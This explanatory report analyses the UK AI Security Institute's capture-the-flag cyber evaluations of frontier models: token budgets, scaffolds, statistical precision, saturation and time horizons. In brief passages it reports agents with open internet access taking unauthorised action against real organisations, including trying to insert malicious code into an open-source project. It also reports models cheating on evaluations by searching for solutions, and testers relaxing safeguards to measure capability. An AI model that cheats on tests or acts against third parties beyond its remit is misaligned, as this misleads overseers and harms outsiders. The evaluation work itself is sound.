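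OpenAI's system card gives GPT-5.5's limit as 50 million tokens per attempt, the same as Mythos Preview's on the advanced tasks. The two press reports of the institute's GPT-5.5 results, by The Decoder and Digital Watch, don't give the token budget or the number of attempts for the suite. The number of attempts was probably the same as for Mythos Preview. A pass@5 score normally takes at least five attempts per task, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model for the institute's cheating study, which is five attempts at each of 95 tasks.

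The budget for the basic tasks is less certain. OpenAI mentions only the 50-million-token limit and reports that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the easier tasks. The Decoder reported that every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. That report seems to conflict with Mythos Preview's score of 85% on apprentice tasks in April, when it had 2.5 million tokens per attempt. One explanation is that the institute had raised the basic-task budget to 50 million tokens by the time it published the GPT-5.5 results. If so, the two models' published scores on the basic tasks aren't directly comparable.

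### How much difference the budget makes

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to pay for very long attempts. Models often lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular published in March 2026, found that extra tokens were starting to improve results.

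AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on part of their private test collections. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Both older and newer models did better with more budget, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If AISI's collection was about the size of the one McFadyen and colleagues used, a 10-million-token limit would have made around six solvable tasks look too hard for every model.

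Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, and the success rate rises by 25 points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points.

Each successive gain of 5.4 points takes more tokens. Going from 2 to 4 million tokens per attempt adds 2 million, while going from 25 to 50 million adds 25 million for the same gain. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, since success rates can't exceed 100%. The example is an illustration, not a measured result. AISI cautions that it had too few attempts to estimate true success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

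McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they studied on the institute's tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, but their threshold for improvement was low. They counted a model as still improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, a model could meet that standard with two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens. The result is good evidence that scores can keep rising past 50 million tokens, but it doesn't show that a much larger budget would greatly raise every model's score.

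AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, provides more direct evidence for the strongest models. It reports that the latest models scored even higher on the suite with budgets of 100 million tokens or more. It also compares the smallest number of tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take. A task that takes a human one minute typically takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions. A tight token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens a model's estimated time horizon.

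The relationship is loose, though, since 2.5 million tokens were enough for GPT-5.5 on most of the suite's longest tasks. Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same work. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the institute's tasks, more consistently and with less output. But these are averages, and AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test collection.

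AISI still uses a 2.5-million limit to track progress over time, because results are only comparable if every model has the same limit. It acknowledges that this limit understates what recent models can do.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Someone could also divide 50 million tokens among 25 attempts of 2 million each. In AISI's example, a single short attempt succeeds 5% of the time. If that were the chance on every task, at least one of 25 independent attempts would find the flag about 72% of the time, compared with 30% for one long attempt.

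However, the 5% is an average over tasks that may vary widely in difficulty. If the model solved one task in 20 every time and never solved the rest, 25 short attempts would solve no more tasks than one. The institute's suite probably falls somewhere between that case and one where the model has a 5% chance on every task.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade-off on five collections of tasks outside cybersecurity. Dividing the budget among ten attempts raised the share of solved problems by 19 points on expert knowledge questions, but by only 6 points on command-line tasks. The command-line tasks are more like capture the flag, because an agent has to work step by step and loses its progress when it starts again. This suggests that long attempts are a sensible choice for the suite, though the researchers didn't test this on the institute's own tasks.

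### What a test costs

With the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. The average is probably much lower because many attempts end well before the limit and some models are cheaper. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 steps cost from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and a few approached $100.

Five attempts at each of the 95 tasks make 475 runs. At $10 per run, testing one model on the whole suite would cost about $4,750. This estimate is rough because the $10 average comes from earlier models on part of the collection, and GPT-5.5 may have had different prices and used a different number of tokens. The basic tasks probably cost less than average. Even if every run cost $60, the total would be $28,500, not counting staff time or the computers that host the tasks.

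Models with the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, on tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at their developers' advertised prices. An equal limit in dollars would have allowed DeepSeek's model far more tokens.

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This includes the money spent on failed attempts, which an attacker or defender would also have to pay.

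Suppose a model that costs $1 per million tokens makes ten attempts at the library task. One attempt would reach the flag after 2 million tokens, five after 4 million and one after 30 million. The other three would use up any budget without reaching it.

| Token budget per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 5 million | 6 | $42 | $7 |
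| 50 million | 7 | $202 | About $29 |

When the budget is smallest, nearly all the money goes on attempts that stop too soon, and when it is largest, most goes on three attempts that would have failed anyway. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their difficult tasks, and suggest that evaluators look for the lowest point to avoid overspending.

The cheapest budget may understate risk. In this example, it would miss the seventh success, which a well-funded attacker might pay for. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets to show what people with different amounts of money could do. Cost per success also falls as models improve. According to OpenAI, Irregular found that GPT-5.5's cost per success was 2.7 times lower than GPT-5.4's on its tests of longer attacks.

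### How much the scaffold matters

The nearly 10-point gain from a better scaffold in the 2025 trends report was on a development set, tasks that staff use to try out changes. Staff improved the agent's command-line tool, its standing instructions and how it handled longer tasks. The old and new scaffolds both had 2.5 million tokens per attempt. To reach a 25% success rate, the new scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as one that staff hadn't optimised, a saving equivalent to almost three doublings of the budget.

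Part of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. According to the main text of the trends report, the gain was on the development set, but the chart caption describes that set as separate from the tasks in the results. If staff measured the gain on the same tasks they used to improve the scaffold, they may have fitted the scaffold to those tasks.

The result is also a year old, and scaffolds may matter less now. On a public software engineering test in late 2024, the best specialised scaffolds raised success rates by almost 40% over a basic one, but the gap had narrowed by the time of the report. AISI hasn't ruled out that scaffolds remain important, since the gap could also have narrowed because the test had become too easy or because nobody had yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

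The institute uses a simple scaffold for its comparisons over time and accepts somewhat lower scores. It probably used a similar scaffold for GPT-5.5's 71.4%, but neither press report describes it. The same model might score higher with a more developed scaffold.

### Safeguards and internet access

A model can fail a task because it refuses to try. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate filters, called classifiers, to block harmful exchanges. Testers measuring hacking skill have to get around both, or the scores will partly reflect the safeguards. In the institute's 2026 tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, so staff repeated those attempts a few times.

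OpenAI gave the institute two saved versions of GPT-5.5, one representative of the launch version and one less likely to refuse cyber requests. It isn't public which version produced the 71.4% or whether OpenAI's classifiers were switched off. Digital Watch reported that the institute warned its results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can access, which suggests that at least some safeguards were relaxed.

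The clearest account of the institute's test conditions comes from three months later, in AISI's *Incident Report* on a July 2026 test on cyber ranges. The agents had open internet access and the developers' classifiers were off, which AISI describes as standard in its cyber testing at the time. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and decided to require staff to justify internet access for each future test.

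It is less clear how much of this applied to the 95 tasks. In the same report, AISI says it already used "fine-grained network controls" in all its other evaluations. These presumably limit what an agent can reach online without necessarily cutting it off. The cheating study fits this reading, because models commonly tried to cheat by searching the internet for solutions. In one faulty cyber test, a model ran its own code on an outside service. GPT-5.5 therefore probably had some internet access in its April test, but no public source confirms this.

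Internet access makes a test more realistic, because real attackers can look things up. It should help less on the institute's private tasks than on public competition problems, but an agent could still find documentation, tools or an article about a similar flaw. A score with internet access therefore partly reflects how well the model uses what other people have written.

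## How did GPT-5.5 score, and how precise is the result?

GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate on the expert-tier tasks in the results the institute published on 30 April 2026, but its lead over Claude Mythos Preview was too small to show which model was better. The Decoder and Digital Watch reported the same four scores. GPT-5.4 is an earlier OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 4.7 is an Anthropic model. The last column is inferred from the percentages.

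| Model | Expert-tier success rate | Successes out of 105 attempts (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 99% of its attempts at practitioner tasks, according to The Decoder. If the suite has 20 to 30 practitioner tasks and the model tried each five times, it failed once or twice. It also got full scores on the basic tasks, like every other leading model.

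Even a full score leaves some uncertainty about how a model would do on similar tasks outside the suite. By a common rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no failures. The institute's 70-task subset has 43 basic tasks, so if each counts as one trial, GPT-5.5 could still fail up to about 7% of similar tasks.

### The evidence for 21 expert tasks

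The institute hasn't published the number of expert tasks in the full suite, but the scores suggest there are 21. If a model makes five attempts at each task, 21 tasks give 105 attempts, and all four scores match a whole number of successes out of 105. Most other task counts don't fit the scores. With 20 tasks, every score would be a whole percentage, and with 22, no number of successes would give 52.4%.

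The system card that OpenAI published on 23 April allows a second check, because it includes pass@5 scores. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks at least once in five attempts and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, which match 19 and 15 tasks out of 21. (GPT-5.5's later success rate is also 71.4%, but only because 15 out of 21 is the same fraction as 75 out of 105.)

The count of 21 tasks is inferred from the margins of error, not published, but it is very likely correct. OpenAI gives margins of 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points, exactly what the usual formula for a 95% interval produces with 21 tasks. The percentages would also fit 38 and 30 out of 42 tasks, but the margins would then be 9.0 and 13.8 points.

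If it is right, expert tasks make up 22% of the suite, about twice their share of the 70-task subset. The subset has eight expert tasks, so about half of the other 25 tasks would be expert tasks.

The pass@5 scores also show that GPT-5.5 could solve more of the expert tasks than GPT-5.4, though its average reliability on the ones it could solve was about the same. In the results that OpenAI published, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of its attempts. Its 70 successes were spread over the 19 tasks it solved at least once, while GPT-5.4 had 55 successes spread over 15 tasks. Each model found the flag in just under three-quarters of its attempts on the tasks it could solve.

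### Standard errors and 95% intervals

A standard error measures how far a score would typically fall from its true value by chance. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Either can follow a "±" sign, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the precision by a factor of about two.

Secondhand summaries of the institute's results give margins of 8.0 points for GPT-5.5, 8.7 for Mythos Preview and 9.8 for GPT-5.4. Neither The Decoder nor Digital Watch includes the margins, so they are less certain than the scores.

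Comparing two models requires the margin of error on the difference between their scores. If the errors are independent, this is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is √(8.0² + 8.7²), or about 11.8 points. If the published margins are standard errors, 11.8 is also a standard error, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large.

| GPT-5.5 compared with | Gap in points | 95% margin if the published margins are 95% intervals | 95% margin if they are standard errors |
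|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2.8 | 11.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 24.8 |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is well within the margin of error, whether the published margins are 95% intervals or standard errors. It comes to three attempts out of 105, so the order would have reversed if GPT-5.5 had failed two more attempts and Mythos Preview had succeeded in two more. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is clearly larger than chance would explain if the margins are 95% intervals, but not if they are standard errors.

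They are almost certainly standard errors. OpenAI gives GPT-5.4's score as 52.4% ± 19.2, and 19.2 is 1.96 times 9.8. OpenAI's pass@5 margins are 95% intervals, so this one presumably is too, which would make 9.8 the standard error. Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, also has a built-in function for standard errors, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes.

On this reading, the 95% interval is about 56% to 87% for GPT-5.5 and about 52% to 86% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 1.5 standard errors. If the two models were equally good at expert tasks in general, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 13% of the time. This is decent evidence that GPT-5.5 is better, but it doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

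According to OpenAI, the institute judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on the capture-the-flag tasks but added that the result was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than Mythos Preview, but the scores can't establish that it is the better hacker. Axios gave that impression by reporting that GPT-5.5 "outperformed" Mythos Preview without mentioning a margin of error.

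### Why repeated attempts add less than new tasks

The standard error of GPT-5.5's score is 8.0 points. It would be about 4.4 points if all 105 attempts were independent, but they aren't, because a model tends to get the same result each time it tries the same task.

For example, the village library's cipher task requires the player to recognise a subtle mathematical flaw. A model that knows about this kind of flaw will probably find the flag in all five attempts, and one that doesn't will probably fail all five. The four attempts after the first therefore add little information about how the model would do on a different expert task. One attempt at each of five different tasks would test five different sets of knowledge.

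Miller divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts. One comes from which tasks happen to be in the test, and the other from the randomness of the model's output on a given task. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each:

variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

*B* is how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task, and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. The standard error is the square root of the total. Running more attempts per task reduces only the *W* part of that total, while adding more tasks reduces both parts.

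In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks, which makes *B* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. Applied to tests of different sizes, these values give the following standard errors:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 21 | 10.9 |
| 21 | 5 | 105 | 7.5 |
| 21 | 10 | 210 | 6.9 |
| 42 | 5 | 210 | 5.3 |
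| 105 | 1 | 105 | 4.9 |

Making five attempts per task instead of one is worthwhile, but going from five to ten hardly improves precision. In this example, the standard error for 21 tasks would not fall below 6.3 points even with unlimited attempts. GPT-5.5's reported standard error of 8.0 points, from 105 attempts, is about what 32 independent attempts would give.

When AISI estimated time horizons in May 2026, it accounted for uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. It used a computer to draw a random set of tasks from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draw runs within each task and recalculate the result. It repeated this 1,000 times and used the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty. Resampling only the runs would have made the estimates look more precise than they were.

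By a rough estimate from the published figures, randomness between attempts gives each model's expert score a standard error of only about 3 points, so the 95% margin on a difference between two models is about 8 points. This is the relevant margin for comparing models on these 21 tasks alone. GPT-5.5 is clearly better than GPT-5.4 on them, but its lead over Mythos Preview could easily disappear if the institute ran the same tasks again.

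The wider margins apply to a broader claim about expert-level tasks in general. They rest on the assumption that the 21 tasks are like a random sample from a much larger pool. But a small number of specialists wrote the tasks and may have favoured certain kinds of problem, which a margin of error doesn't account for.

### Comparing the models task by task

The comparisons so far treat each model's score as a separate measurement. The models attempted the same tasks, so the institute could instead compare their scores on each task and average the differences. Miller recommends this method, called paired analysis, because it stops differences in task difficulty from obscuring differences between models.

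Suppose two models try the same five tasks five times each. Model A finds the flag 5, 5, 3, 1 and 0 times, and model B finds it 5, 4, 2, 0 and 0 times. Their success rates are 56% and 44%. If we treat these rates as separate measurements, the 12-point gap between them has a standard error of about 29 points, mostly because some tasks are much harder than others. But on each task, A's success rate is either equal to B's or 20 points higher. Because these differences vary so little, their average has a standard error of only about 5 points.

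How much paired analysis helps depends on whether the same tasks tend to be hard for each model. In the example, they almost always are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Wang that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

A correlation of a little over 0.4 between GPT-5.5's and GPT-5.4's scores on each task would make the 19-point gap statistically significant at the usual standard. A stricter calculation, which allows for the small number of tasks, would require about 0.5. Scores from two models by the same developer could well be that correlated, so the institute may already have the data to show that GPT-5.5 is better at expert tasks in general.

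A paired analysis almost certainly couldn't distinguish GPT-5.5's score from Mythos Preview's. The correlation between the two models' per-task scores would have to be about 0.99, which is unrealistic when each attempt's result is partly random.

The institute would need an impractical number of tasks to reliably detect a gap as small as the one between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, it would take roughly 1,400 expert tasks, with five attempts at each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. With 21 tasks and the same correlation, the gap would have to be about 23 points for the institute to have the same chance. Miller's general advice is that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions.

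A test that small can still show large changes, such as the rise from no expert tasks solved before April 2025 to success in about seven in ten attempts a year later, but it is poorly suited to ranking the leading models. The institute could make its comparisons more precise without revealing any tasks by publishing the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between each pair of models' scores, as Miller recommends.

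### Scores that changed within two weeks

AISI reported in mid-April that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts on expert tasks, but in the results from 30 April its score was 68.6%. GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.7% in OpenAI's system card to 71.4% a week later. Mythos Preview was therefore about six points ahead in the first pair of scores and almost three points behind in the second.

With 21 tasks, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes in the system card to 72 in the later results, and GPT-5.5 went from 70 to 75. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% in both.

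There is no known published reason for either change. The simplest explanation is that the institute ran the tests again and got slightly different results. A change of five successes on the same 21 tasks is only a little more than one standard error for the difference between two sets of runs, so it would not be unusual. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing this kind of test, points out that two scores for the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Mythos Preview's score changed by 4.4 points, while the gap between it and GPT-5.5 was 2.8 points.

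Some indirect evidence suggests that the institute did more runs with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate of complete takeovers of The Last Ones, the simulated company network, also rose from one in ten in the system card to two in ten in the later results.

The institute might also have changed the tasks, as it did later in the year. But GPT-5.4's identical scores suggest that the expert tasks stayed the same between 23 and 30 April. The institute could still have changed them between the Mythos Preview post and the system card. The rounded 73% fits 77 successes out of 105, but it also fits many other totals, so it is weak evidence that the tasks were the same.

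A third possibility is that staff corrected some of the results. Excluding a success that a model got by cheating would lower its score. In the institute's later study of cheating, Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, The Decoder reported. Repairing a faulty task could raise a score, and AISI described one cyber test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. Both changes in April were equal to five attempts, the number that a model makes at each task. A correction to one task could produce a change of that size, but so could many other patterns of changes, and there is no evidence that cheating or a faulty task affected the April scores.

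A change to the scaffold or token budget could also have moved the scores.

The 30 April scores are better to use because they are newer and cover all four models together. At the end of May, the web version of OpenAI's system card still listed the older figure of 66.7% for GPT-5.5.

### The versions that the institute tested

OpenAI's system card confirms that the institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release, but OpenAI doesn't describe either of the two versions it supplied as an unfinished or weaker model. There is no good evidence that the 71.4% score understates what the released model could do.

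The version matters more for Mythos Preview, because AISI reported in May that it had received a newer version since its first tests, with stronger cyber results. A switch to that version is unlikely to explain the fall from 73% to 68.6%, since it should have raised the score. The dates also make a switch unlikely, because AISI described the newer version as different from the one in its previous reports.

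Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview. The early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at developing exploits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber tests, including the institute's four tiers, into one index. On this index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals are wide and overlap.

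GPT-5.5's near-tie on the expert tasks therefore seems to be with the early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's May post doesn't include an expert-tier success rate for the newer version, which might have been well ahead of both.

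## Can the suite still measure the strongest models?

The suite is now too easy to separate the strongest models, a problem testers call saturation. GPT-5.5 scored high enough that only the expert tier still had much room for improvement. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had succeeded in 95% of its attempts at the institute's expert-level tasks. The suite still works for comparing weaker models, but the institute now relies on simulated networks to test the strongest ones.

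### Saturation, tier by tier

A task helps to compare two models only if one of them does better on it. If the flag were on the front page of the village library's website, every model would find it. Adding fifty tasks like that wouldn't show which model was the better hacker.

The basic tasks were the first to become too easy. In 2025, the best models failed about half of their attempts at apprentice tasks. The Decoder reported that every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks by February 2026 at the latest, although larger token budgets may explain part of the improvement.

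GPT-5.5 then reached a 99% success rate on the practitioner tier. After that, only the expert tier, about 21 of the 95 tasks, could distinguish between the leading models.

Even the expert tier may be close to saturation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports the institute's expert-level results as 95.0% ± 9.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.0% ± 11.6 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4% in April, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

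Judging by the margins of error, the institute seems to have used a different set of tasks from the 21 in April. If the margins are 95% intervals from the usual formula, one of 9.8 points is possible only if all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were on the same task. Those failures make up 5% of its attempts, and a single task can account for that many only if there are 20 tasks or fewer. With five attempts per task, 16 is the only number of tasks that fits both scores and both margins. The institute may have left out some of the April tasks or replaced them. A larger token budget could also have raised GPT-5.5's score.

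The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol extends to 104.8%, above the maximum possible score, which shows how little room the test has left to measure improvement. The 10-point gap between the two models is also smaller than its 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so the expert tasks alone can't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is better. The gap was wider on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, which GPT-5.6 Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, though chance could explain part of that gap too.

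Other collections of short tasks have had the same problem. OpenAI replaced its set of public capture-the-flag challenges because models had saturated most of it. The new set has 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them in July, at most five months after OpenAI chose them.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved all 22 Atomic Tasks in Irregular's tests at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra solved only 20, even though Irregular judged it stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of its collections. On Irregular's tests of longer attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Ranking these two models by how many of the short Atomic Tasks they solved would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

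GPT-6 Astra has no known public score on the institute's suite. As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no posts about the suite's results dated after July.

### Turning success rates into hours

The institute also uses the suite to estimate time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Unlike a percentage, it has no fixed maximum, so in principle it can keep rising as models improve.

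AISI first assigns each task a human completion time, which it got by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and using expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to human completion time. The time horizon is the completion time at which the curve passes a chosen success rate, usually 80%.

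AISI uses a logistic curve, which has an S shape and stays between 0 and 100%. A common form is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours. The number *a* sets the model's chance on a one-hour task, and *b* sets how steeply its chance falls each time the task length doubles.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1. The model's chance of success is 73% on a one-hour task and 50% on a two-hour task, so its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% time horizon is much shorter, because the curve passes 80% at about 46 minutes.

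AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

### From eight months to 4.7

To estimate how quickly time horizons are growing, the institute fits an exponential curve to the results for the most capable model at each point in time, then calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

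In November 2025 AISI estimated that both the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Horizons grow about 2.8-fold in a year if they double every eight months, and nearly sixfold if they double every 4.7 months. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release about the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gave the eight-month figure in December 2025, two months before the institute's internal estimate fell to 4.7 months.

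The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit. The similar result is reassuring because METR uses different tasks, but both estimates rest on few models.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Results from newer models won't settle this if the suite can't measure their horizons either.

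### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, the institute needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. GPT-5.5 solved all six on every attempt, though it managed this on one of them only without the token cap. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with the cap in place.

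A model that never fails a 12-hour task would get the same results on the suite whether its limit was 15 hours or 150. This is why the margins of error for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend so far upwards. AISI estimates these margins by drawing random sets of tasks. If a set includes few tasks that the model failed, the fitted curve hardly falls and the estimated horizon becomes very long.

Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons. But for the strongest models, the capped horizon increasingly reflects how much they can do within the cap rather than the hardest task they can do.

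In July AISI reported that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, with the same models, increased the estimated 80% horizon at the current frontier from roughly two hours to 14 hours. At the February rate of progress, this sevenfold increase would take about 13 months. For one other recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to four hours.

The 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on the curve continuing in the same way beyond 12 hours. It is consistent with AISI's statement in May that it couldn't calculate horizons without the cap, because the July analysis still had a limit of 50 million tokens and used a penalised fit, a method that discourages extreme curves. This method can produce a finite estimate even when a model almost never fails, but the estimate then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The 14-hour estimate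 is good evidence that the two-hour figure is far too low for a well-funded user, but much weaker evidence that the true horizon is close to 14 hours.

The growth rate also depends on the token budget. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 4.7-month figure therefore partly results from the cap, and progress may have been faster for anyone who allowed longer attempts.

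The institute could add longer tasks, but timing three experts on ten 40-hour tasks each would take 1,200 hours of work. The new tasks might also soon be too short to measure the strongest models, because a time horizon of 14 hours that doubles every 4.7 months would reach 40 hours in about seven months.

Longer tasks wouldn't solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same scaffold. According to OpenAI, METR didn't consider the time horizon a robust measure of what the model could do.

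### Perfect on the longest tasks, 71.4% on the expert tier

GPT-5.5's near-perfect results on the longest tasks are compatible with its 71.4% success rate on the expert tier, because a long task may need little expertise, like the village library's loan records, and an expert task may be short, like the library's cipher.

The institute hasn't said how many of the six longest tasks are in the expert tier. GPT-5.5 appears to have had 75 successes in 105 attempts at 21 expert tasks. If all six of the longest tasks are among them and the model solved each one every time, they account for 30 of those successes, leaving 45 in 75 attempts at the other 15 tasks, or 60%. If none of the six is an expert task, the success rate on shorter expert tasks is the same as the overall expert rate, 71.4%. Either way, GPT-5.5 did worse on expert tasks that take less than eight hours than on the longest tasks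 in the suite.

The reverse-engineering puzzle that GPT-5.5 solved in about 10 minutes may be one of the six, because Digital Today reports that it takes a human expert 12 hours, the same as the longest task in the suite. An expert may spend much of that time reading machine instructions, which a model can do quickly.

GPT-5.5 also needed surprisingly few tokens for the longest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires grows in proportion to the time a human needs, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. By that rule, a 12-hour task should need roughly 6 to 12 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Either the longest tasks are unusually easy for models, or GPT-5.5 used tokens unusually efficiently.

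The human times could also be wrong. AISI has only a few human baselines for the six longest tasks, and a different expert might have been much faster. If some of these tasks take an expert only three or four hours, GPT-5.5's results on them are less surprising.

The mismatch between length and difficulty probably also explains why the frontier estimate was only about two hours with the 2.5-million-token cap, although the best models solved nearly all the tasks of eight hours or more. The curve AISI fits normally falls as tasks get longer, and it can't fall for middle-length tasks and then rise again for the longest ones. Enough failures on shorter tasks can therefore pull the curve below 80% at two hours, even if the model solves all the longest tasks.

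Six tasks are too few to show whether long cyber tasks in general are easy for models. The institute could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing success rates for each combination of tier and task length, which wouldn't reveal any flags.

### Open-weight models

The suite can still measure models that score well below its ceiling. In July 2026 AISI used the 70-task subset to estimate how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed ones. It looked for closed models with similar scores and counted the months between the release dates. It made the same comparison on The Last Ones.

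| Open-weight model | Closest match on the suite | Closest match on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, which is 7 months older |

AISI concluded that open models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier, so its lag there was probably longer than seven months. AISI gives less weight to cyber range results because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

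The lag between closed and open models matters because developers can monitor a closed model, block dangerous requests or withdraw it, but they can't do this with an open model once people have downloaded it. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to find and fix weaknesses before an open model catches up. They may have slightly less time than estimated, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

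An open model that lags by four months can still be much weaker than the best closed one. GLM-5.2 came out in June, two months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made large jumps, and it matched models from before those jumps. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open models would have matched GPT-5.5 between late August and late November 2026, and the suite would have become nearly as saturated for them as it is for closed models. In July, the best open model still seemed to fall short of GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, run jointly by the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2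 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

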